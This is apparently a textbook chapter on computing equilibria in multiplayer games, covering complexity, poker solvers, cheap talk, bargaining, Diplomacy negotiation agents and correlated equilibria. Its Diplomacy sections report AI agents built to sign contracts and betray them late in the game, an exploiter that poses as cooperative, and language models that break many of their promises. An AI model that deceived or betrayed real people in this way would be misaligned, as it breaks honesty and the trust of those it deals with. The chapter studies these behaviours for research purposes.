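An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size. Linear programming finds an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time. No known algorithm does this for all general-sum games, even those with two players.

Computer scientists often show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete. That approach suits yes-or-no questions, but the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined a class called *PPAD* for search problems such as finding an equilibrium, where a solution always exists but may be hard to find.

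The problem that defines the class concerns a huge set of points joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, and a short program computes the neighbours of any given point. One known point has an arrow going out but none coming in. The task is to find another point where a path begins or ends. Such a point must exist, because the set is finite and a path from the known point can never revisit a point. But the number of points doubles with every extra binary digit in their labels, so following the arrows can take far too long. A problem is *PPAD-complete* if it is in the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore provide one for every problem in the class.

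Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed how to build games whose equilibria encode the ends of such paths. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, for three-player games in 2005 and for two-player general-sum games in 2006. Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025) note in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete with two or more players.

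A three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard as a two-player general-sum game. Brown and Sandholm give the reason in a single step. Take any two-player game and add a dummy player who makes no decisions and receives

$$u_3=-(u_1+u_2).$$

The payoffs now add up to zero, but the first two players face the same choices and payoffs as before, so the equilibria have not changed. An algorithm for three-player zero-sum games would therefore solve every two-player general-sum game. For example, the first two players could be the partners in the button game, with each gaining 1 and the dummy losing 2 whenever they press the same side. The only difficulty in this zero-sum game would be coordination.

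These results concern the worst case, and many games are much easier. Černý and colleagues point out that the probability that a game with random payoffs has an equilibrium in which no player randomises approaches $1-1/e$, about 63%, as the game gets larger. Tests on random games can therefore make a solver look better than it is.

### What solvers can handle

Recent solvers start from a set of equations that describe an equilibrium. Let $v_i$ be the most that player $i$ can earn against the other players' strategies. Then for every action $a$,

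$$\sigma_i(a)\,\bigl(v_i-u_i(a,\sigma_{-i})\bigr)=0,$$

which means that an action either has probability zero or earns as much as the best action. With three players, $u_i$ contains products of the other two players' probabilities, so methods for linear problems no longer suffice.

Černý and colleagues search for strategies that minimize the largest violation of these equations. Their algorithm divides the space of strategies into regions, solves a simpler problem to get a lower bound on the violation in each region, and discards regions that cannot improve on the best solution so far. It solved all 96 test games within an hour each, including games with six players and six actions per player. Two earlier exact methods solved about a fifth of them. But in these games all players move once, at the same time, and the solver needs the full payoff table, which already has 46,656 entries per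 player with six players and six actions each.

Three-player Kuhn poker is the standard test for games with hidden cards. Each player antes one chip and receives one card from a four-card deck of jack, queen, king and ace. In a single round of betting, one player may bet a chip, and the others must then call or fold. The highest remaining card wins. The game tree has only 601 nodes and 48 information sets.

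In *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) wrote the equilibrium equations for game trees and gave them to a commercial optimisation program. The program quickly solved a game with some clearly bad actions removed, such as folding the ace, but failed on the full game. In the follow-up, *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) proved limits on how large the auxiliary variables in the equations can be, so the program no longer had to search an unbounded range.

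For larger decks, *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) uses a method that does not guarantee an exact answer. The method computes each player's best response, adds up how much each player would gain by deviating alone, and adjusts every strategy slightly to reduce the total. The table shows these methods' results on three-player Kuhn poker.

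| Deck | Method | Computation | Most any one player could gain by deviating, in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cards, bad actions removed | Quadratic programming | 2.47 seconds | $1.4\times10^{-17}$ |
| Four cards, full game | Quadratic programming | Unsolved after 24 hours | No solution |
| Four cards, full game | Quadratic programming with limits | 0.6 to 16.3 seconds | Below $10^{-12}$ |
| Five cards | Projected exploitability descent | 20,000 steps | 0.0016 |

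Tighter limits did not always make the solver faster, and the timings come from single runs on one small game. With five cards, the exact solver found nothing in eight hours. With six cards, CFR and *fictitious play*, in which each player best-responds to the average of the others' past strategies, did better than projected exploitability descent. The best results came from running fictitious play for 1,000 rounds and then switching to the new method. This combination brought the largest gain well below 0.0001 chips. Three-player Leduc hold'em, still a toy game, is already too large to store in the form these methods need.

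In three-player Kuhn poker, players' average winnings also depend on which equilibrium they play. Ganzfried compared his solution with one from an older method. In his, players 1 and 2 each lose 0.0208 chips per hand and player 3 wins 0.0417. In the other, player 2 loses the same amount, but player 1 loses 0.0276 and player 3 wins 0.0484. In the family of equilibria known from earlier work, such differences depend on how often player 2 bluffs after player 1 checks (declines to bet). Player 1 does better in Ganzfried's solution, but player 2 has no financial reason to prefer either one.

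Even the smallest gains in the table therefore give no protection to a player whose opponents have computed a different equilibrium.

### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm avoided the problem by dropping equilibrium as a goal for Pluribus, their program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They argued that an equilibrium of such a game is impractical to compute, and that a player who had one could still do badly if the other five played differently. In their view, no other solution concept had convincingly overcome these shortcomings, so they proposed to judge the program by its results and aimed for an agent that "empirically consistently defeats human opponents".

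Pluribus learned by self-play, without any human games, using Monte Carlo CFR. Each training round updated the strategy of one of the six players, and early rounds, when play was close to random, received less weight. Like other poker solvers, the program grouped similar hands, and it considered only 1 to 14 bet sizes at each decision. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, at an estimated cloud-computing cost of $144.

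With six players, CFR is not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, but it does eliminate actions that are always worse than some alternative.

During play, Pluribus used the resulting blueprint mainly for the first round of betting and searched for a better strategy after that. Search in a game with hidden information can go wrong if it assumes that the opponents' later strategies are fixed. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing rock looks harmless against an opponent who mixes evenly, but the opponent can switch to paper. Pluribus therefore let every player choose among four ways of continuing from the point where its search stopped looking ahead: the blueprint, and versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. A one-sided strategy would then lose to at least one of these within the search. Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it might hold before acting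 on its actual cards, so that its bets revealed less about them.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two experiments. In the first, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won at least $1 million at poker. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. Win rates are in thousandths of a *big blind* per hand, where the big blind is a forced bet of $100. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) gives the full figures, which include a correction that removes much of the effect of luck.

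| Experiment | Pluribus's win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 47.7 | 25.0 |
| Five copies against Elias | 40.2 | 21.9 |
| Five copies against Ferguson | 25.2 | 20.2 |
| Five copies against both, combined | 32.7 | 14.9 |

Brown and Sandholm call a win rate of 47.7, or about $4.77 per hand at these stakes, very high for this form of poker. The evidence that Pluribus was profitable is reasonably good, with one-sided p-values of 0.028 for the first experiment and 0.014 for the combined second one. The size of its advantage is uncertain, since a conventional 95% interval for the first experiment runs from about −1 to 97. Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, although the professionals knew which player was the program and could look for weaknesses.

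The second experiment resembles the test in the definition of Nash equilibrium, since one player looks for a better strategy while the other five keep theirs fixed. Neither Elias nor Ferguson found one, though two people playing 5,000 hands each can't rule one out. The first experiment goes beyond that definition because all five opponents chose their own strategies. It is good evidence that a self-play strategy can succeed against several opponents even when no theorem guarantees it. But neither experiment tested Pluribus against a coalition. The organisers asked the professionals not to collude, and the copies of Pluribus couldn't collude deliberately because they didn't know who their opponents were or adapt to them.

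### Why poker may be a forgiving game

Poker bans collusion, which removes the threat that ruined Bob's position on the beach. The draft tournament rules in *The Lemonade Stand Game* explicitly allowed programs to collude if they could work out how. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* points to another reason for Pluribus's success. Poker players often fold early until only two remain, which leaves something close to a two-player zero-sum game. Such two-player situations are rare in Diplomacy, and alliances are crucial.

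Some of the two-player guarantees return if a game consists entirely of two-player contests. In a *polymatrix game*, each player chooses one strategy and uses it against every opponent separately, and the payoffs from these contests are added up:

$$u_i(\sigma)=\sum_{j\ne i}u_{ij}(\sigma_i,\sigma_j).$$

The game is a *zero-sum polymatrix game* if all the players' payoffs add up to zero.

In these games, self-play with vanishing regret leads to an equilibrium again. The two-player proof replaced an opponent's sequence of strategies with their average. With two opponents, this usually fails. Suppose Bob and Carol both press left in odd rounds and right in even rounds. They always match, but two players who followed their average strategies would toss separate coins and match only half the time. In a polymatrix game, Ann's payoff never depends on whether Bob and Carol match, so the averages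 are enough. If each of $n$ players has average regret of at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\sum_i\max_x u_i(x,\bar\sigma_{-i})\;\le\;\sum_i(\bar u_i+\varepsilon)\;=\;n\varepsilon,$$

because the average payoffs $\bar u_i$ add up to zero. The payoffs from the average strategies $\bar\sigma$ also add up to zero, so the players' possible gains from deviating come to at most $n\varepsilon$ in total. Yang Cai, Ozan Candogan, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2016) showed that linear programming can also find an equilibrium of these games efficiently.

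Zero-sum polymatrix games do not automatically restore the other guarantees. Suppose Bob must take one chip from either Ann or Carol, who have no choices to make. Both of Bob's options are equilibria of this zero-sum polymatrix game, but Ann loses a chip in one and nothing in the other. An equilibrium strategy is safe, even against a coalition, if it is also an equilibrium strategy in each two-player contest taken separately, because the minimax theorem then limits the loss in every contest. Revan MacQueen and James Wright (2023) extended this idea to games that only approximately break down into two-player contests, and tested it on Leduc poker.

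The two-player guarantees can also hold in games between two teams. Brown and Sandholm give the example of Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Players on a team share an objective and can communicate freely, so each team counts as one player in game theory. Diplomacy has neither structure. Its players have separate interests, and whether France takes Burgundy can depend jointly on a supporting order from Germany and an attack by Italy.

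## Talk and agreements between players

Pluribus and the programs that play No Press Diplomacy never had to negotiate. In ordinary Diplomacy, as in most dealings between people, players talk before they act. Game theorists call the simplest form of this *cheap talk*, meaning messages that do not directly change any payoff, do not bind the sender and cannot be checked. Such messages matter only if they change what the players expect of one another.

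In a two-player zero-sum game, cheap talk cannot change the value. Suppose the game is worth $v$ to Ann and $x^*$ is her equilibrium strategy. If the players can send messages, she can always send the same one, ignore Bob's, and play $x^*$. Her messages then reveal none of her private information, so Bob's behaviour is equivalent to some strategy in the original game, and she still earns at least $v$. Bob can hold her to $v$ in the same way. Talk may still fool a weak opponent, but a player can ignore it without lowering the payoff she can guarantee.

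This argument fails with three players. On the lemonade beach, Ann and Carol could both gain by closing in on Bob together. They only need to agree in private, and neither risks anything by keeping the agreement, because a player who moves alone loses nothing. Their agreement can hurt Bob even if he ignores their conversation.

### Babbling and private codes

In a new version of the button game, only one of the two buttons pays in each round, chosen with equal probability. Ann can see which button pays, but only Bob can press one. She may send him one word, "left" or "right", and both earn 1 if he presses the paying button.

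If Ann names the right button and Bob does as she says, they always earn 1, and neither can do better. But if Ann chooses her word by tossing a coin and Bob ignores it, they earn ½ on average, and this is also an equilibrium, because Bob can't learn anything from a random word and Ann can't influence Bob while he ignores her.

Every game with cheap talk has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which players send messages unrelated to what they know or plan, and ignore the messages they receive. Any equilibrium of the game without messages becomes a babbling equilibrium when players add such messages to it. Players have no reason to listen, since the messages carry no information, and they can't gain by changing what they send while everyone ignores it.

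A third possibility is that Ann says "left" when the right button pays, and Bob presses the opposite of what she says. They earn 1 every time. In general, let $\tau$ be any permutation of the available words. If the sender replaces each word $m$ with $\tau(m)$ and the listener applies $\tau^{-1}$ before reacting, every action and payoff stays the same. So any informative equilibrium is still an equilibrium after the words are shuffled. With ten words, there are 3,628,800 ways to shuffle them.

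An agent therefore cannot work out from equilibrium reasoning that it should speak English. The refinements from two-player games don't help either, because they depend on payoffs, information and mistakes, which are identical in the honest code and the reversed one. Agents from two self-play runs may communicate perfectly within their own run and still score 0 in cross-play. Designers who want a program to talk to people have to supply the language from outside the game, as Cicero's designers did by training the Diplomacy program on human conversations.

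### How much a biased adviser can say

Ann and Bob want the same thing in the button game. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) asked how much information a speaker conveys to a listener when the two want slightly different things.

In the standard example, a sender sees a number $\theta$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message to a receiver. The receiver then picks an action $a$ and loses $(a-\theta)^2$, so she wants $a$ to equal $\theta$. The sender loses $(a-\theta-b)^2$, where $b$ is his bias. With $b=0.1$, he always wants an action 0.1 higher than she does.

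Exact honesty is not an equilibrium. If the receiver believed every report, the sender would add 0.1 to each. Vaguer statements can survive, however. Suppose he says "low" when the number is below some border $t$ and "high" when it is above. Her best responses are the midpoints of the two ranges, $t/2$ and $(1+t)/2$. A sender who sees exactly $t$ must be indifferent between them, or senders just to one side of the border would switch words. His ideal action, $t+0.1$, must therefore lie halfway between her two responses:

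$$t+0.1=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{t}{2}+\tfrac{1+t}{2}\right)=\tfrac{t}{2}+\tfrac14,\qquad\text{so } t=0.3.$$

The receiver picks 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". At the border the sender would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both.

A third meaning isn't possible. The same indifference condition makes each range $4b$ wider than the one below it, which is 0.4 here. Three ranges would have widths $w$, $w+0.4$ and $w+0.8$, which add up to more than 1 however small $w$ is. In general, $N$ different meanings require $2N(N-1)b<1$. A bias of 0.01 therefore allows up to seven meanings. If the bias is ¼ or more, only babbling is possible.

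| | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| "Low" and "high", split at 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Exact honesty (not an equilibrium) | 0 | 0.010 |

The sender loses least if he always reports the exact truth. Before seeing the number, he would commit to doing so if he could, but he cannot make a binding commitment through cheap talk.

When Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang (2006) ran a version of this game in the laboratory, senders were more truthful and receivers more trusting than in the most informative equilibrium.

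### Does it help that people share a language?

Joseph Farrell argued in the late 1980s and early 1990s that theorists had created the problem of shuffled codes themselves. People arrive at a game already speaking a common language, so the listener understands a message and only has to decide whether to believe it. In the original button game, the partners must press the same side. Ann says "I'll press left." If Bob believes her, he will press left, and it is then in her interest to do what she said. Farrell and Matthew Rabin later called such a statement *self-committing*. On this view, literal meaning selects the equilibrium, because it is the only one that a player has believably proposed.

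In 1990, Robert Aumann used a version of the *stag hunt* to object. In this game, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Each cell gives Ann's payoff, then Bob's.

| | Bob hunts stag | Bob hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Ann hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Ann hunts hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Suppose Ann says she will hunt stag. The statement is self-committing, since she would want to keep her word if Bob believed it. But even if she plans to hunt hare, she prefers Bob to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would say "stag" whatever she intended, so Bob learns nothing about her plan from what she says. He should hunt stag only if he thinks the probability that she will do so is above 7/8, and her statement gives him no new reason to think it is.

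Farrell and Rabin acknowledged in their 1996 survey of cheap talk that this argument was strong, but suspected that talk would lead the hunters to choose the stag anyway. Experiments mostly support them, though the effect depends on whether one or both players can send messages. Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross (1992) had people play a stag hunt for money. Without messages, the players almost never reached the better equilibrium. They reached it about half the time when one player could announce a plan, and about nine times in ten when both could.

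The same team had found the opposite pattern in 1989 in a game where the players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. Announcements by one player raised coordination from about half of all rounds to about 95%. Simultaneous announcements by both barely helped, presumably because each could name their own favourite. So a second player's announcement adds reassurance when the problem is trust, but it brings back the disagreement when the players want different outcomes.

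Gary Charness (2000) tested Aumann's argument more directly by changing whether the sender wrote the message before or after choosing an action. When the message came first, pairs usually hunted the stag. Messages worked much less well when the sender had already chosen. This weaker effect fits Aumann's reasoning, which assumes that the speaker has already decided. People who speak first may still be deciding, so making a promise may influence their own choice.

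### Two fair rules, no deal

Even partners who understand and trust each other have to settle on one agreement among several. The usual answer in game theory is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which Nash also published in 1950. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be what the two sides get if they fail to agree. Among the deals that leave neither side worse off than that, the solution is the one that maximises

$$(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2),$$

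the product of the two sides' gains. Nash derived it from four conditions. No other deal should be better for both. If the situation is symmetric, the two sides should get the same. Measuring one side's payoffs in different units should not change the choice, and neither should striking out deals that nobody would have chosen. His product is the only rule that meets all four, provided the players can also agree to lotteries between deals.

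Now suppose the two possible deals are worth (9, 1) and (4, 4), and failure is worth (0, 0). A rule that maximises total welfare selects the first deal, because its payoffs sum to 10 rather than 8, while Nash's rule selects the second, because the product of its payoffs is 16 rather than 9. If lotteries are possible, Nash's rule gives the first deal a probability of 4/15, for expected payoffs of about (5.3, 3.2), and the total-welfare rule still selects (9, 1).

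Both rules treat the players alike, but only the total-welfare rule depends on comparing one player's gains with another's. If we double the second player's numbers, the deals become (9, 2) and (4, 8), which changes the total-welfare rule's choice but not that of Nash's rule. If one company trains its negotiating agent on total welfare and another uses Nash's product, each agent may hold out for a deal that its makers consider fair, and both may end up with nothing.

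Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this *normative disagreement* in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They point out that it mostly doesn't arise in symmetric games. If two players must choose between payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), a public coin toss maximises every impartial measure of welfare. Their asymmetric example offers (4, 1) and (2, 2). Choosing (4, 1) maximises total welfare, choosing (2, 2) protects the worse-off player, and tossing a coin between them maximises the Nash product.

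To see how this affects learning agents, Stastny and colleagues trained pairs separately and then matched agents from different training runs (cross-play). They used two training methods. One, a form of tit-for-tat, trains agents to cooperate according to a chosen welfare rule and to punish a partner that defects. The other accounts for how an agent's behaviour will change what its opponent learns. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a simple coin-collecting game, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, agents typically cooperated in cross-play. In the asymmetric bargaining games, cross-play scores fell slightly when the agents followed the same welfare rule and sharply when they followed different ones. In one game, the tit-for-tat agent treated some of its partner's attempts at fairness as defection and punished them.

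The proposed remedy is to give an agent a list of acceptable rules instead of one. When the agent detects that its partner is following a different rule on the list, it picks again at random, and it punishes only real defection. Agents then failed to coordinate only if their lists had no rule in common. But an agent that accepts either of two rules will always end up with the one its partner prefers if the partner accepts only that one. Every negotiator therefore has some reason to bring a short list, and if both do, they may again end up with payoffs of (0, 0). The experiments also assumed that the agents knew each other's payoffs, which real negotiators have reasons to hide.

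### Contracts in Diplomacy

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, gave DeepMind's No Press Diplomacy agents a way to make deals. These agents had learned first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning (trial and error). They negotiated under one of two protocols, exchanging formal contracts about the next turn rather than messages in English.

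The *Mutual Proposal* protocol lets each pair of players agree only on peace, which takes effect if both propose it. Neither may then move into a province the other occupies or a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else to do so. In the *Propose-Choose* protocol, a contract lists the exact order for every unit on both sides. Each player offers one contract to each of the others, then chooses one of the contracts it has offered or received. A contract takes effect only if both players choose it, so a player who makes greedy offers is likely to be left without a partner.

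To evaluate a contract, an agent samples what the other players might do next turn and uses a neural network to estimate everyone's chance of winning from the resulting positions. Under Propose-Choose, it then ranks contracts by Nash's product. Estimating what each side would get without the deal is harder, because a player that rejects one deal may make another. If France turns Germany down, for example, France may sign with England instead and do better than it would alone. The agent therefore simulates several rounds of bargaining among all seven players and raises each player's no-deal value to reflect what it could get with its best alternative partner.

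With binding contracts, negotiators won up to 56% more often than silent agents under the peace protocol, and up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators. Since they all ran the same algorithm, they could not misunderstand a message or disagree about which bargaining rule to use. The experiment therefore isolates the remaining difficulty of whether players keep their word.

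In real Diplomacy, nothing forces players to keep their agreements. Kramár and colleagues built a *Conditional Deviator*, which signs contracts and then looks for the most profitable orders, assuming its partners will keep their side. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

The experiments tested two defences against deviators. One kind of agent stops negotiating with a player for the rest of the game once that player breaks a contract. This shrank the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. *Sanctioning* agents go further and try to hurt the offender. From the moment player $j$ breaks a contract, a sanctioning agent $i$ chooses orders to maximise $V_i-V_j$, its own estimated chance of winning minus the offender's. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents.

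A more sophisticated cheat, the *Learned Deviator*, keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. Against six sanctioning agents, the best version honoured 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its detailed ones. Under the peace protocol, it typically broke a contract around turn 82, in games that lasted 101 turns on average, and won 53% of the games in which it did so. Over all games, it won only 1.7% more often than a sanctioning agent under the peace protocol and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose. Human players sometimes follow the same plan, staying loyal for a long time and betraying once, late in the game.

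The threat of sanctions thus makes nearly all the talk truthful, but the experimenters built the agents to carry out that threat. Punishing an offender takes effort away from winning, so a selfish player might prefer not to punish once a contract is broken. Subgame perfection is meant to rule out threats that a player would not want to carry out. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium, since agents that keep learning may stop punishing or start cheating. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or reputations that carry over between games, could sustain cooperation.

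### Changing what the players want

Standard Diplomacy limits how honest players can be with each other, because the seven scores have a fixed total and an alliance can gain only if someone else loses. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the objective. At the end of each year, every player receives one point for each supply centre they control, minus one for each unit they have on the board. The game ends after a fixed number of years with no winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible. Because units now lower a player's score, all seven players can gain by disarming together, but a player without units is easy to attack.

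Mukobi and colleagues proved that mutual disarmament can be an equilibrium on a simplified board with at least six players. Each player takes one neutral centre, everyone disbands their units in an agreed year, and if anyone cheats, the others seize that player's centres. Any year works except two years before the end, when a cheat still has time to grab undefended centres and the others have too little time to respond. Disarming earlier is better for everyone but demands more of them, because they must be able to rebuild and organise a joint punishment. When two players border the same neutral centre, there are two efficient equilibria and each of these players prefers a different one, so the bargaining problem returns.

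*Welfare Diplomacy* reports tests of language models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in which seven copies of a model played each other for ten game years with three rounds of messages per turn. GPT-4 achieved the highest welfare, measured by the product of the players' scores, while many of the other models did no better than random play. Players also took far fewer centres from one another than in the standard game.

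The cooperation was easy to exploit. The team built an exploiter that behaved like GPT-4 until the others had few units left or three years had passed. It then switched to a policy trained on standard Diplomacy, conquered what it could, and disarmed again near the end to collect its points. The exploiter profited even when it was the only one among the seven players. The language models kept disarming next to an aggressive neighbour and went on attributing peaceful motives to it long after it had attacked. They cooperated as the equilibrium prescribes but did not carry out the punishment that sustains it, whereas DeepMind's sanctioning agents were built to punish. With only five games per condition, the rankings of individual models are rough.

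### Language models at the negotiating table

A language model can already use English before it plays, so it does not face the problem of private codes. But studies from 2025 have found mixed results on whether its messages are credible and whether talking helps it.

*SPIN-Bench* (2025) compared models with and without a negotiation phase in standard Diplomacy. OpenAI's o1, a strong planner, ended with markedly fewer supply centres when it could negotiate. DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline, and some other models improved slightly. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) found something similar with two newer models, o3 and Kimi-K2. Each played France in 20 games against six copies of a small open model. Without talk, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on a score that combines survival, centres and speed of victory. With talk, its lead was only 0.65 points, which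 could easily be due to chance, and they did not report a test of whether the two leads differ. Duffy and colleagues speculate that o3, which kept unusually good relations with its neighbours, became reluctant to take territory from allies.

They also counted broken promises in eight games per model. One copy of GPT-4o picked out promises in the messages, and another checked them against the orders that followed. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%, but the rates depended heavily on what the model had promised.

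| Promises broken | To defend or not attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues think this pattern shows that models understand which promises it would hurt them to keep, but incompetence would produce much the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing. To keep a promise of support, it must give a valid order that matches its partner's move, and the game rejected 6–14% of the models' orders as invalid. The count treats a failure to act as a broken promise, so it can't separate lies from mistakes. The judges agreed on only 84% of a sample of messages.

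*SPIN-Bench* found that over 98% of models' messages matched their stated objectives. This is compatible with the figures above, because it compares messages with stated objectives rather than with the orders the models then gave. A partner deciding whether to rely on a promise needs to know whether the orders will match it.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label messages from about 4,000 online games between people for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, reasoning, apologising and paying compliments. Players who used any of the eight in a given year tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlations were modest, from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. Eventual winners also used the tactics more often than losers with the same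 number of centres. These findings don't show that the tactics cause success, because players who write more use more of every tactic, and those whose alliances are going well may have more to write about.

Li and colleagues then asked three language models to write the next message in 1,000 human negotiations. The models used a different mix of tactics from people, and the one trained to imitate another model's step-by-step reasoning differed most. Further training on 18,420 messages from phases in which the human players had gained centres brought all three closer to human style, although reassurance and personal thoughts remained difficult. The retrained models did not play full games, so it is unknown whether negotiating more like a person would win them more centres or make them more reliable allies.

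## Correlated and communication equilibria

Players who cannot rely on each other's promises may still be able to coordinate through a *mediator*, a trusted third party who advises them but cannot force them to comply. A traffic light is one example. Drivers stop at red for their own good, as long as they expect the cross traffic to go on green. In 1974 Robert Aumann formalized this idea as a solution concept called correlated equilibrium.

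### Chicken with a mediator

In the game of Chicken, Ann and Bob drive towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each cell gives Ann's payoff, then Bob's.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the Nash equilibria, one player goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, both randomise. If Bob swerves with probability $q$, Ann earns $6q+2(1-q)=2+4q$ by swerving and $7q$ by going straight, and these are equal at $q=2/3$. Each player then earns 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine.

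Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each player only their own move. If Ann hears "straight", she knows that Bob heard "swerve", so obeying earns her 7 instead of 6. If she hears "swerve", Bob is equally likely to have heard either word. Swerving then earns her (6+2)/2 = 4 on average, and going straight earns (7+0)/2 = 3.5. She should therefore obey in both cases if Bob does, and the same holds for him. When both obey, each earns (6+2+7)/3 = 5 on average.

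A *correlated equilibrium* is a probability distribution $\pi$ over joint actions in which no player can gain by disobeying a recommendation, provided the others obey. For every player $i$, recommended action $a_i$ and alternative $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi(a_i,a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\bigr]\;\ge\;0.$$

These inequalities are the *obedience constraints*. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent of each other. Because the constraints are linear in $\pi$, linear programming can easily find a correlated equilibrium in two-player games, including the one with the highest total payoff. Hartline (2026) notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that finding a Nash equilibrium in these games is intractable.

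In Chicken, we can do this by hand. Let the mediator choose "both swerve" with probability $x$ and each of the two lopsided outcomes with probability $y$, so $x+2y=1$. A player who hears "swerve" obeys if $6x+2y\ge 7x$, which means $x\le 2y$. The average payoff, $6x+9y$, rises with $x$, so the best choice is $x=1/2$ and $y=1/4$, which gives each player 5.25. Adding any chance of a crash would lower this payoff.

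The mediator must give each player their recommendation in private. If Ann heard both recommendations and both were "swerve", she would go straight. With public signals, the players can only randomize among Nash equilibria. For example, a public coin toss between the two lopsided equilibria gives each player 4.5 on average.

### Deciding before the advice arrives

In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, players have to decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear its recommendation. The constraint is that no player would do better by committing in advance to some fixed action $a_i'$:

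$$\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,u_i(a)\;\ge\;\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,u_i(a_i',a_{-i}).$$

In Chicken this changes nothing, because always going straight differs from obeying only when the recommendation is to swerve. With three actions the two concepts can differ. Hartline uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and both lose 6 if they tie. The only Nash equilibrium is to mix evenly, which averages −2 because a third of the rounds are ties. A mediator who draws evenly from the six outcomes without a tie raises the average to 0. This is a correlated equilibrium because a player told to choose paper, for example, faces rock or scissors with equal probability and breaks even, while switching would risk a tie.

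Suppose the mediator uses only two outcomes, scissors against paper and paper against scissors. A player who hears "paper" knows she will lose and would switch to rock, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium. But a player who has to commit before hearing the recommendation can't use this information. Always playing rock earns 0, the same as following the mediator, and the other two fixed actions do much worse because of the ties, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

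### What no-regret learners reach

Outside two-player zero-sum games, vanishing regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose any number of players have played $T$ rounds of a game, and a mediator picks one of those rounds at random and recommends to each player the action they took in it. A player who obeys expects her average payoff over the $T$ rounds, while a player who commits to a fixed action expects the average payoff it would have earned against the others' actual moves. The most she could gain by committing is therefore her average regret. If nobody's average regret exceeds $\varepsilon$, the record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within $\varepsilon$, as *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) states for $n$ players. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023)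 proves that in two-player zero-sum games, the players' marginal strategies then form a $2\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

Reaching a full correlated equilibrium requires low *swap regret*, a stricter criterion. Swap regret measures what a player would have gained by replacing one action with another wherever she used it, such as playing rock in every round where she played paper. Hartline describes how to build a learner with low swap regret from ordinary no-regret algorithms. A player with $k$ actions runs $k$ copies of a no-regret algorithm, one per action, and each copy outputs a mixture to play instead of its action. She plays a mixture that stays the same when every action is replaced by its copy's output. Her swap regret is then at most $k$ times the regret of a single copy.

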